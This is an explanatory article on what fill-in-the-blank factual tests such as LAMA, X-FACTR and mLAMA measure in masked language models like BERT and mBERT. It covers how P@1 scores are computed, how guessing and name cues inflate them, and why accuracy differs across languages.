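# What fill-in-the-blank factual tests measure in multilingual masked language models, and where their scores mislead

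## How a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge works

A fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge, or cloze test, checks whether a language model can supply the missing word in a sentence that states a fact. A researcher takes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France", hides "France", and compares the model's prediction with the hidden word. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the best-known English test of this kind, LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Other researchers then translated its facts into dozens of languages to find out whether a model that completes a sentence correctly in English also does so in Finnish or Hindi. Scores differed a great deal between languages and between kinds of fact. Researchers disagree about what the scores measure, since a model can produce the right word without having stored the fact.

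### Masked language models and tokens

A masked language model learns to predict words hidden in a text from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15 percent of the positions in each passage at random, and the model had to predict the original word at each one. The program replaced the word with a special mask token at 80 percent of these positions, replaced it with a random word at 10 percent, and left it unchanged at 10 percent. For example, if the program picked "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model would usually receive "my dog is [MASK]", but sometimes "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the texts that people later give the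 model contain no masks. A factual test does contain one, so it closely resembles the training task.

A decoder model, the type behind today's chatbots, predicts each token using only the text before it. It can complete "The capital of France is", but it cannot use words that come after the blank.

After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the original word. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. It does this the same way whether or not the word completes a fact. If the training text often has "France" after "Paris is the capital of", learning that pattern lowers the penalty. Learning only to favour country names after "capital of", or frequently mentioned countries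 over rarely mentioned ones, also lowers it, but by less.

A model reads and predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. English BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A frequent word usually has its own token, while the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits rarer words into pieces. For example, it splits "flightless" into "flight" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Each mask stands for one token, so a single mask can be filled by "flight" but not by "flightless".

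To fill a blank, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller BERT, 24 in the larger) then repeatedly updates every vector with information from all the others. The final vector at the masked position reflects the whole sentence around it. From that vector the model computes a score s for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

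p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

Here w is one candidate token, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a token that scores three points higher than another gets about twenty times the probability.

### mBERT and XLM-R

mBERT, one of the two models that most multilingual tests of this kind examine, is the multilingual version of BERT. It has the same design and training procedure but was trained on text from the 104 largest Wikipedias. Wu and Dredze (2019) explain in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* that the training used no dictionaries, translated sentence pairs or links between articles on the same subject. It sampled small Wikipedias more often than their size would warrant, and large ones less often. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) points out that the model also receives no marker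 of the input language, so any difference in what it does in Italian and in Dutch depends on the words of the prompt.

All 104 of mBERT's languages share one vocabulary. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) counts 119,547 entries, though other descriptions give 110,000 or 120,000. Divided evenly, that would be about 1,150 entries per language, compared with 30,000 for English BERT, but many entries are used in several languages. Wu and Dredze give the example of "DNA", which appears in both Chinese and English text. Still, a name that is one token in one language may be several in another. "Hamburg" has its own entry, but the tokenizer splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "##bourg". Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, who translated LAMA into 53 languages, give this example in *Multilingual LAMA* (2021).

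Multilingual models do not seem to need these shared entries to connect languages. For *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), researchers shifted every character of English Wikipedia by a large constant, producing a "Fake-English" with the same grammar and content as English but no characters in common with any other language. A bilingual model trained on this text lost very little of its ability to transfer skills from one language to the other. The experiment tested general language tasks, however, and names may well behave differently.

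XLM-R came from Facebook AI a year after mBERT. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages in 100 languages, with a shared vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Its two sizes have 270 and 550 million parameters, while mBERT has a little under 180 million. The amount of text ranges widely, from 301 gibibytes for English to 1.6 for Swahili and 0.1 for Oromo. To keep the languages with the most text from dominating training, Conneau and colleagues raised each language's share of the text to the power 0.3 before sampling. By file size, English has nearly 190 times as much text as Swahili, but it was sampled only about five times as often, because 190 to the power 0.3 is about 5.

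This sampling repeats the Swahili text without adding to it. If a fact appears on none of the Swahili pages, the model can get it right in Swahili only by guessing or by cross-lingual transfer, which means correctly recalling in one language a fact learned from text in another. Adding languages also leaves less of the model's capacity for each one. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 training languages to 100 in comparable models, accuracy on a test of sentence inference fell from 71.8 to 67.7 percent. They found that larger models lose less accuracy.

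### From a fact to a score

The facts usually come from a database such as Wikidata, which stores them as triples of subject, relation and object. One such triple is (France, capital, Paris). For each relation the researcher writes a template, a sentence with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]." The same template serves for every country. With the subject filled in and the object masked it becomes a prompt:

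"The capital of France is ___."

The model then returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher sorts the tokens by probability. The figures below are invented to show what the result looks like.

| Rank | Prompt about France | Prompt about Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris (0.58) | Sydney (0.41) |
| 2 | Lyon (0.07) | Canberra (0.33) |
| 3 | Lille (0.03) | Melbourne (0.09) |

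The top prediction for France matches the recorded object, so that fact scores 1. The fact about Australia scores 0, although "Canberra" came a close second. P@1, or precision at one, is the share of prompts for which the top prediction is the recorded object. For these two facts, P@1 is 50 percent. A looser version, P@10, counts a prompt as correct if the recorded object is among the ten highest-ranked tokens.

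Real predictions show how strict the rule is. Petroni and colleagues list the five completions that the larger version of BERT rates most likely for each of a sample of prompts. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which the database records as Florence, "Rome" and "Florence" both have a log probability of −1.8 to one decimal place (a probability of about 17 percent if the logarithm is natural). "Rome" is listed first, so the fact scores 0. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", the top prediction is "dogs" but the recorded object is "dog", so this fact also scores 0.

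The top-ranked token can still have a low probability. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the public description page for mBERT, shows the model's output for "Hello I'm a ___ model." The top prediction, "model", has a probability of 10 percent, followed by "world" and "data" at about 5 percent each. The five listed tokens together have a probability of less than a quarter. P@1 counts a top prediction the same way whether its probability is 10 percent or 99 percent.

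Petroni and colleagues found that BERT's top predictions were more often correct when their probability was high. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, had eight masked language models and a larger group of decoder models choose among fixed sets of answers, and compared the probability of the chosen answer with the share of correct choices. On their simplest measure, the average gap between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, ran from 0.40 to 0.59 for the masked models and from 0.08 to 0.40 for the decoder models. The smaller XLM-R had the largest gap. The masked models were far too confident, which is a decent reason to score only how they rank the answers rather than their probabilities.

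A test covers many relations, and there are two ways to combine them. One can average over facts, so that every prompt has equal weight, or compute P@1 for each relation and average the results. Petroni and colleagues average over relations, and so do Kassner and colleagues. The part of LAMA that comes from a collection called Google-RE is small enough to check by hand. These are the scores of BERT's larger version:

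| Relation | Facts | P@1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.4 |
| Place of death | 765 | 14.0 |

The average over relations is (16.1 + 1.4 + 14.0) / 3 = 10.5 percent. Weighting each relation by its number of facts gives about 11.0 percent. The two averages are close here because the largest and smallest relations have similar scores. They would differ more in an invented test with 900 facts about capitals, at 90 percent correct, and 100 facts about birthplaces, at 10 percent correct. The average over relations would be 50 percent, and the average over facts would be 82 percent.

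Averaging over relations keeps one large relation from dominating the result, but it also gives each fact in a small relation more weight than a fact in a large one. In Google-RE, one place-of-death fact counts nearly four times as much as one place-of-birth fact.

### The LAMA test

Petroni and colleagues assembled LAMA from four English sources. Google-RE contains facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses the three relations in the table above. T-REx, the largest part, supplies 34,039 Wikidata triples in 41 relations, with at most a thousand per relation. ConceptNet is a collection of common-sense statements such as "birds have feathers", and LAMA uses 11,458 of them across 16 relations. For the last source, SQuAD, Petroni and colleagues rewrote 305 questions about Wikipedia passages as statements with a blank, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became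 "The theory of relativity was developed by ___."

The researchers kept only facts whose object is a single token. Predicting several tokens would have required extra choices, such as how to compare a one-token answer with a three-token answer, and they feared these choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. (Later researchers devised scoring rules for answers of several tokens.) For the same reason, they dropped two Google-RE relations, in which most objects have more than one token. They also had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models in the comparison shared, because a longer list of candidates makes it harder for the right one to come first.

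To interpret the scores, Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the masked object in a sentence that expresses that fact. They assume that models which rank the right tokens high "have more factual knowledge". They add that the scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different template might have produced a right answer where theirs did not. This accounts for missed answers, but not for right answers from a model that has not stored the fact. With enough of those, a score could overstate what the model knows.

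The next table gives P@1 in percent, averaged over relations for sources that have them. "Fixed answers" is a baseline that ignores the subject and always predicts the relation's most common objects in the test data. "Extraction" is a conventional system that builds a knowledge base by extracting triples from sentences. Transformer-XL is a decoder model.

| Source | Fixed answers | Extraction | Transformer-XL | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
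|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 22.0 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 5.7 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | – | 3.9 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The main result was BERT's performance against the extraction system, which Petroni and colleagues had helped generously. They gave that system the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, and they credited it for finding any triple of the right relation in such a sentence, even with the wrong subject or object. BERT was given no such sentence at test time and had no training for the task, yet its larger version did better on Google-RE and came within two points on T-REx. On SQuAD, it stayed well behind DrQA, a question-answering system that looks up Wikipedia articles and scored 37.5. Counting the top ten answers instead of only the first narrowed the gap, with BERT at 57.1 and DrQA at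 63.5.

The T-REx row is important because most later multilingual tests build on it. Fixed answers alone score 22.0 percent there, about two thirds of BERT's 32.3 percent. BERT may well have earned its score without relying on fixed answers, but a score of 20 on T-REx would not be evidence that a model knows facts about particular subjects. The overall score also hides large differences between types of relation. BERT's lead over Transformer-XL does not show that masked models do better than decoder models, since BERT had about thirty times as much training text.

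LAMA was appealing partly because it needs only one sentence per relation and a pretrained model, with no further training. A conventional knowledge base requires a fixed list of relations and a chain of programs that find names in text, match them to entries and extract the relations, with errors building up along the way. A common alternative for testing a model is to train a small classifier on its internal vectors and see what the classifier can recover. But as Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) point out in their survey *A Primer in BERTology*, the more complex the classifier, the less clear it is how much of the result comes from the original model. A cloze test is easier to interpret in this respect because it adds no component that could learn the facts by itself. It also scores a model and a knowledge base on the same triples with the same measure.

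Petroni and colleagues left open how the model arrives at a right answer. They warned that BERT might not have achieved its good results on Google-RE "for the right reasons", as it might have learned which words tend to occur together without anything like understanding the sentences. Their finding that BERT did better across T-REx when the object was frequent in its training text, but not when the subject was, also suggests this. If correct answers came mainly from stored facts about the subject, one would expect more text about the subject to help. The finding is only a correlation, and it does not show how BERT reached any single answer.

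The problem persists in newer models. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied decoder models that learned English first and Persian afterwards. They allow that a correct Persian answer may come from a fact carried over from the English text, a fact learned directly from the Persian text, or a shallow cue, such as a Persian name that makes an Iranian city likely. To tell these apart, they had to remove facts from the training data and retrain the models.

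## What a right or wrong answer can show about knowledge

BERT correctly fills the blank in "The native language of Jean Marais is ___" with "French", but it wrongly predicts "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who gives the same two answers. The contestant scores 50 percent but may not have known either answer, and could have guessed both from the names, because Jean is a typical French name and Ceccaldi sounds Italian.

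### Four explanations of a correct answer

The answer "French" for Marais could come from recall, meaning that BERT's training text linked Marais to the French language and the model's parameters preserve the link. It could also come from a surface cue, here the first name. A third possibility is that the model favours a frequent answer. French is the recorded object for more than half of the facts in LAMA's native-language relation, so predicting it for everybody would work well. Finally, the model can be right by luck, for example when several candidates have nearly the same score and the right one happens to rank first. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, a paper on human test-takers, describes lucky guessing as an outcome rather than a strategy. That description also fits a masked language model, because its top answer to a given prompt does not vary and luck means only that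 nothing about the fact produced that answer.

The explanations can overlap, because the name, the wording of the relation and a stored fact may all raise the score of the same token. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, sorted LAMA's facts into easy and hard ones by whether simple statistical patterns could predict them, but they still could not tell which explanation accounted for a particular answer from BERT.

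Models may often answer correctly without recalling the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts, all from the decoder model GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably relied on cues such as names. A second count, which may overlap with the first, found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorised, because few people look up their subjects on Wikipedia. Both counts are rough because they rest on indirect signs.

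### When a wrong answer is the prompt's fault

A wrong answer is also ambiguous. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranks Intel first and Microsoft second. For "DirectX is created by ___", it ranks Microsoft first, which is correct. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that accuracy with any given prompt is only a lower bound on what a model knows. A model that learned a fact from a sentence such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may fail to produce it when given "Barack Obama was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues had defended their own lower-bound claim by comparison with a database. If a database stores a relation as "works-for" and a user types "is-working-for", the user gets nothing, even though the database contains the fact.

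To raise the bound, Jiang and colleagues collected alternative templates for each relation. They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both a subject and its object, and made others by translating templates into German and back. They then used a separate set of triples to choose the best template, or to learn how to weight the templates in a combined answer. The table gives P@1 in percent on the T-REx part of LAMA.

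| Templates used | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's original template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template for each relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the original templates missed facts that BERT could supply. The last row is harder to interpret. Nobody could query a model this way in practice, because picking the template that works requires knowing the answer. Each additional template also gives the model another chance to guess right. If one wording tends to produce "French" and another "English", the pair is marked correct for every speaker of either language.

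The lower-bound argument has remained popular. *AutoPrompt* (2020) repeats it for automatically generated prompts, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that both masked and decoder models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 recent decoder models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original article up to the missing name, and either let it continue the sentence or asked for the name directly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when the same models had to answer questions without the article or step-by-step reasoning, they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. Because a long passage can make guessing easier, the researchers tried to select only facts that a reader could not guess from it.

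Zhong and colleagues asked whether the bound is really a lower bound. They replaced the words of the template with vectors and tuned these on known facts, which raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA to 48.6 percent. But the same tuning produced some correct answers with an untrained network whose parameters were random. The prompts had captured regularities in the tuning facts, such as which object is most common. A simple classifier that only counted words in the subjects' names, with no language model, scored 24.6 percent on LAMA after training on similar facts.

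P@1 is a lower bound on the share of facts for which some wording produces the right answer. It is a lower bound on the share of stored facts only if right answers always come from stored facts, but a model can guess correctly even from hand-written templates, which involve no tuning.

### The effect of guessing on a score

Suppose a model recalls a share k of the facts in a test and guesses the rest. "Guessing" here covers surface cues, frequent answers and luck. If a share g of the guesses is right, then

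accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

The same formula appears in research on exams. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) simulates five-option questions by setting g to 1/5. This assumes that people who do not know the answer choose blindly, but *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) points out that most examinees know enough to make an informed guess. For language models, g cannot be estimated from the number of options. A blind choice among LAMA's 21,000 tokens would almost never be right, but the fixed-answers baseline scores 22 percent on T-REx.

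The next table applies the formula to three languages, with invented numbers.

| | Recalled (k) | Success rate of guesses (g) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Language B | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Language C | 30% | 10% | 37% |

The model recalls as many facts in A as in B but scores 16 points higher in B. It recalls more facts in C than in B but scores lower in C. Such differences in g are plausible. For example, a name may look less typically French after transliteration into another script, or the most common answer may be a single token in one language and three tokens in another.

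One can solve the formula for k:

k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

A model's accuracy depends on how many facts it recalls and on g, the share of the remaining facts it guesses correctly. A model with 28 percent accuracy recalls 20 percent of the facts if g is 10 percent, 4 percent if g is 25 percent, and none if g is 28 percent. All three cases produce the same score, so g has to be measured separately.

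The value of g should be the success rate on facts the model does not recall. The 22 percent for fixed answers is the success rate on all facts, for a strategy that BERT may not follow, so it may be a poor estimate of g. Using it with the larger BERT's score of 32.3 percent on T-REx would give a k of about 13 percent. Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each distinct object and averaged the results, so that "French" counts no more than any other language. The score for fixed answers fell to 2.2 percent, while the larger BERT's fell only to 25.7 percent. BERT clearly does more than repeat one answer per relation, though this does not rule out guesses from names.

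Measuring g better requires subjects about which the model has stored nothing. Saynova and colleagues used computer-generated names to find out which answers a name or a wording suggests. But an invented person has no true birthplace, so this does not show how often such guesses are right about real people. Another option is to mask the subject as well as the answer and see how often the model is correct from the rest of the prompt alone. Removing facts from the training text and retraining, as Oji and colleagues did, is more direct but expensive.

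The formula can also account for bad prompts. Suppose the model has stored 40 percent of the facts in both A and B, and the prompts bring out half of them. Then k is 20 percent in both languages, as in the table. The score of 28 percent in A understates what the model has stored, and the score of 44 percent in B overstates it. Bad prompts lower a score and correct guesses raise it, so a score could be accurate because the two errors cancel out.

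### What researchers require before they say "knows"

Under Petroni and colleagues' definition, a model needs only one correct completion to count as knowing a fact. Others have added requirements, commonly that the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded. Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time in at least one of two tasks with the original article. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions without the article. Two of these questions ask for the object and two for the subject, in different words. For example, a model should be able to identify both where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

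Checking that an answer is stable across wordings rules out many lucky answers, but not answers based on surface cues. A model that associates Italian names with Italy may well do so under every wording. Poerner and colleagues therefore look for correct answers where the name does not help. They do not count a correct answer about Marais as sufficient evidence of factual knowledge, because BERT rates "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name. If BERT rated neither name as French and still answered correctly, they would count it. That standard seems too weak for a relation in which more than half the answers are "French", because a model could be right about a person with an unhelpful name by giving the most common answer.

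Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, focus on what in the training text caused the answer. If a masked language model completes "Barack Obama was born in ___" with the place that appears most often near Obama's name, its answer does not depend on the word "born", and they do not count it as factual knowledge. They also object to a model that merely repeats the object from one memorised sentence, since it will probably fail on a paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues would say that such a model encodes the fact but does not know it. Elazar and colleagues make an exception for facts missing from the training text. For these, they hold that a good model should make an educated guess, such as Rome for Enrico Fermi's birthplace, and that doing so does not count against its knowledge of other facts.

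*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. All except Williamson's require a known statement to be true.

| Definition | Philosopher | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Sartwell | The model is confident of the statement and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
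| Justified true belief | Nozick | The model is confident of the statement, and there is a rationale for it |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | Williamson | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | Zagzebski | Only truthfulness leads the model to the belief |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | Austin | The model is probably right about the statement and about relevant statements that follow from it |

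Fierro and colleagues tried several of these definitions on Llama 3, a decoder model, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know the statement by the first definition. It meets the second definition because it could correctly explain, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. It also meets Austin's, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. Many people would probably give the same answers, which makes the first definition look very strict. Fierro and colleagues add that a real test would need many more related statements than their example has.

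They place most LAMA-style research loosely under the first and last definitions, but note that it usually leaves out the related statements. They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue won agreement from 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists. It is among the hardest to test, because one would have to show that the model did not guess the answer. When asked whether large language models currently know things, 54 percent of philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes.

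### When correct behaviour is enough

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argue in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that language models cannot replace databases of facts. A user can look up whether a database contains a fact, but a language model gives every possible answer some probability. GPT-3, a decoder model, completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington" at a probability of 21 percent. Turing never married, and Wikidata records that he had no spouse.

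Razniewski and colleagues still see a use for language models as a "second opinion". An editor could check whether a model rates a new triple as likely before adding it to a database, and reject it if not. The model would have to be right often enough, and preferably make different mistakes from the source of the triple, but it would not have to know anything in a philosopher's sense. Calderon and colleagues also define their terms by behaviour alone, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the parameters or training data of commercial models.

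This reply is strongest when the facts in the test resemble the facts the model will be used to check. A model that guesses from names could help an editor check entries for people like Jean Marais, but it would support a wrong entry for Daniel Ceccaldi. The reply also does not address where an answer came from. If a model gives the right birthplace in Finnish, an editor may not care whether it learned the fact from English text or guessed it from the name, but a researcher studying cross-lingual transfer needs to know.

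## Benchmark scores across languages

Two research projects supply most of the scores for languages other than English. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested models in 23 languages, using templates that native speakers wrote. Kassner and colleagues used machine translation to expand LAMA to cover 53 languages, and called the result mLAMA. Both teams found that mBERT answers far more prompts correctly in some languages than in others. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the tests do not contain the same facts in every language.

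### X-FACTR

A fixed template often produces ungrammatical sentences in a language with many word endings. In Russian, for example, the verb in "[X] was born in [Y]" has one form for a man and another for a woman, and the place name changes its ending after "in". X-FACTR's templates therefore list the verb forms and the case of each name. A program then looks up the person's gender in Wikidata, picks the verb form and adds the endings. Native speakers of five languages checked ten finished sentences per template. They accepted 88 percent on average, with 98 percent in Spanish but only 82 percent in Russian and Marathi.

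The 23 languages belong to 11 families and use 10 scripts. They range from English and French to Yoruba and Ilokano, a language of the Philippines. The facts come from T-REx, the source of most of LAMA, and cover 46 relations. For each relation the researchers sampled 1,000 facts, favouring those mentioned often in article summaries from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept answers longer than one token, which LAMA leaves out, and accepted any valid object under any of its names in Wikidata. The score is the average accuracy over relations.

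Jiang and colleagues report that multilingual models stay below 15 percent even in high-resource languages, meaning languages with a lot of digital text, and below 5 percent in some low-resource ones such as Marathi and Yoruba. These are some of mBERT's scores with the simplest way of filling several masks:

| Language | Facts in the test | mBERT accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45,684 | 13.6 |
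| French | 40,240 | 10.2 |
| Vietnamese | 13,642 | 8.3 |
| Swahili | 6,834 | 6.2 |
| Tagalog | 7,116 | 5.4 |
| Greek | 13,034 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 2.5 |
| Russian | 26,265 | 1.9 |
| Japanese | 25,144 | 0.9 |

The English score is much lower than the 31 percent that the smaller English BERT reached on T-REx, mainly because X-FACTR includes longer answers and requires the model to predict their length. More surprisingly, mBERT scores higher in Swahili and Tagalog than in Russian, Chinese or Japanese, which all have far larger Wikipedias. mBERT is unlikely to have learned more facts from Swahili text than from Russian text. One likely reason for the ranking is that about 40 percent of the Swahili answers are single tokens, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the Chinese ones.

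Another reason may be that each language is tested on different facts. Jiang and colleagues did not require a fact to be available in every language, and Wikidata has no Swahili or Ilokano name for many people and places. The English test therefore has eleven times as many facts as the Ilokano one. The entities with a name in a small language are probably not a random sample. If they are mostly countries, capitals and famous people, the test in that language is easier than the English one.

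### mLAMA and the relative score

mLAMA has the same problem, but its authors found a partial solution. Kassner and colleagues started from 37,498 English facts in the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA. They translated the templates with Google Translate, checked that each still had exactly one slot for the subject and one for the object, and took the names from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. Google Translate covered 77 of mBERT's 104 languages. The researchers kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than a fifth of the facts. On average, these languages have 43 percent of the facts.

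They then compared each language with English on the facts that the language has:

relative score = P@1 of the model in the language / P@1 of mBERT in English on the same facts

Two invented languages show what difference this makes.

| | P@1 in this language | P@1 in English on the same facts | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language D, mostly famous subjects | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Language E, many obscure subjects | 24% | 30% | 0.80 |

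The model comes closer to its English performance in language E than in language D. Its raw score is higher in D, but the facts tested in D are easier, as the model's higher English score on them shows.

mBERT performed reasonably well by this measure in 21 of the 53 languages, and its relative score was below 0.6 in the other 32. The scores ranged from about 0.2 to almost 1, with Japanese and Thai among the low-scoring languages. These scores come from typed querying, in which the model chooses only among the objects recorded for the relation, so they should depend less on fluent grammar than X-FACTR's do. On 14 languages that both projects cover, the machine-translated templates scored a point higher than the native speakers' templates with typed querying. However, *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) reports that grammar and word choice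 matter for Llama-2, a decoder model.

The relative score makes each language comparable with English, but D and E are still not fully comparable with each other because their ratios come from different facts. mBERT may lose more accuracy outside English on obscure facts than on famous ones. The ratio also still includes correct guesses. In the earlier invented example, the model recalled equally many facts in A and B but guessed better in B. If B were English, A's relative score would be 0.64 (28 / 44), which would look like a serious loss of knowledge.

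The uneven scores are weak evidence for Kassner and colleagues' conclusion that mBERT has no common representation of, say, Paris across languages, though the conclusion may be true. A model could store a fact once for all languages and still fail in Thai because it processes Thai prompts poorly or has trouble producing Thai names.

### Answers that depend on the language of the prompt

mBERT's wrong answers are better evidence of whether it uses the same knowledge in every language. Kassner and colleagues tested it on the same facts in four languages and counted its most frequent answers. If it used the same knowledge each time, the counts should be similar across languages. For five templates, the table gives the two most frequent answers, translated into English, and how many times mBERT gave each.

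| Template | English | Italian | Dutch | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [X] was created in [Y] | Japan (170), Italy (56) | Italy (167), Japan (92) | Netherlands (172), Italy (50) | Germany (217), Japan (70) |
| [X] is a legal term in [Y] | India (12), Germany (11) | Italy (31), Germany (16) | Netherlands (22), Belgium (12) | Germany (36), Russia (9) |
| [X] has the position of [Y] | bishop (468), God (68) | pastor (289), pope (138) | mayor (400), bishop (276) | economist (261), councillor (108) |
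| [X] is developed by [Y] | Microsoft (177), IBM (55) | Microsoft (217), Apple (49) | Microsoft (200), Nintendo (69) | Microsoft (153), Apple (99) |
| [X] is a member of [Y] | FIFA (126), NATO (33) | FIFA (121), NATO (36) | FIFA (157), WWE (16) | FIFA (118), NATO (38) |

In German, Dutch and Italian, the country of origin mBERT predicts most often is the country where most speakers of the language live. English fits this pattern less well, since the most common prediction is Japan. For positions, the answers differ between languages without any obvious national pattern. Answers such as "God" and "economist" suggest that mBERT often predicted the wrong kind of answer for the sentence. The answers about companies and organisations hardly change with the language.

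Jiang and colleagues found similar patterns when they classified mBERT's predictions by hand. The model often predicted "Athens" for Greek prompts about places, and in Spanish it predicted that most musicians play the flute.

A preference for Italy distorts the score on a factual test, though it is reasonable in a model that learned to predict words in Italian text, which presumably mentions Italy more often than Dutch text does. The preference produces correct answers for Italian works about which mBERT may have stored no facts, and wrong answers for works from elsewhere. Whether it raises or lowers the Italian score depends on how many Italian works the test includes. A test with many Italian works could make mBERT appear to recall far more facts in Italian than in Dutch, even if it recalled the same facts in both.

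### Voting across languages

If each language biases the model toward a different answer, combining its predictions across languages should help. Suppose a model is asked in ten languages where a Japanese film was made. It predicts "Japan" in four of them, and in each of the other six it predicts that language's home country, a different one each time. "Japan" is the most common answer, with four predictions to one for each other country, even though most of the predictions were wrong.

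Kassner and colleagues queried mBERT in multiple languages and took the object it predicted in the most languages. They tested this on all of LAMA and on LAMA-UHN, which omits many facts that are easy to guess from names. The scores are P@1 in percent, with typed querying.

| Model | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| mBERT, English prompts | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| mBERT, vote across languages | 41.1 | 32.1 |

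Voting raised mBERT's score by about six points on both versions and put it ahead of English BERT. The gain is just as large on LAMA-UHN, so it does not seem to come mainly from names that give away the answer.

Kassner and colleagues see the gain as a sign that mBERT can draw on its training on Wikipedias in many languages. Some of the gain may come simply from voting across dozens of differently worded prompts, since combining templates had already raised BERT's score in English alone. A fair test would compare voting across 53 languages with voting across 53 English paraphrases. Without that comparison, one can say that voting cancels some errors, but not that the other languages contributed facts missing from English.

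### Which facts are correct in several languages

Jiang and colleagues counted the languages in which mBERT got each fact right. Of the facts it got right in at least one language, half were correct in only one. Just 3 percent were correct in more than five languages, and in most of these the subject's name contained the answer. Even English and Dutch, the pair with the most in common, shared only 34 percent of their correct predictions.

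The researchers take this to mean that mBERT's knowledge is largely separate in each language. They observe that facts mBERT gets right in only one language tend to be mentioned mainly in texts in that language. For instance, mBERT incorrectly completes the English prompt "Tencent QQ is developed by ___" with "QQ". In Chinese it correctly answers "腾讯", the Chinese name of Tencent, which Chinese texts presumably mention more often. This example is not very convincing, however, because the Chinese prompt begins with "腾讯QQ", and the model could have copied the correct half of that name, just as it could have copied the wrong half in English.

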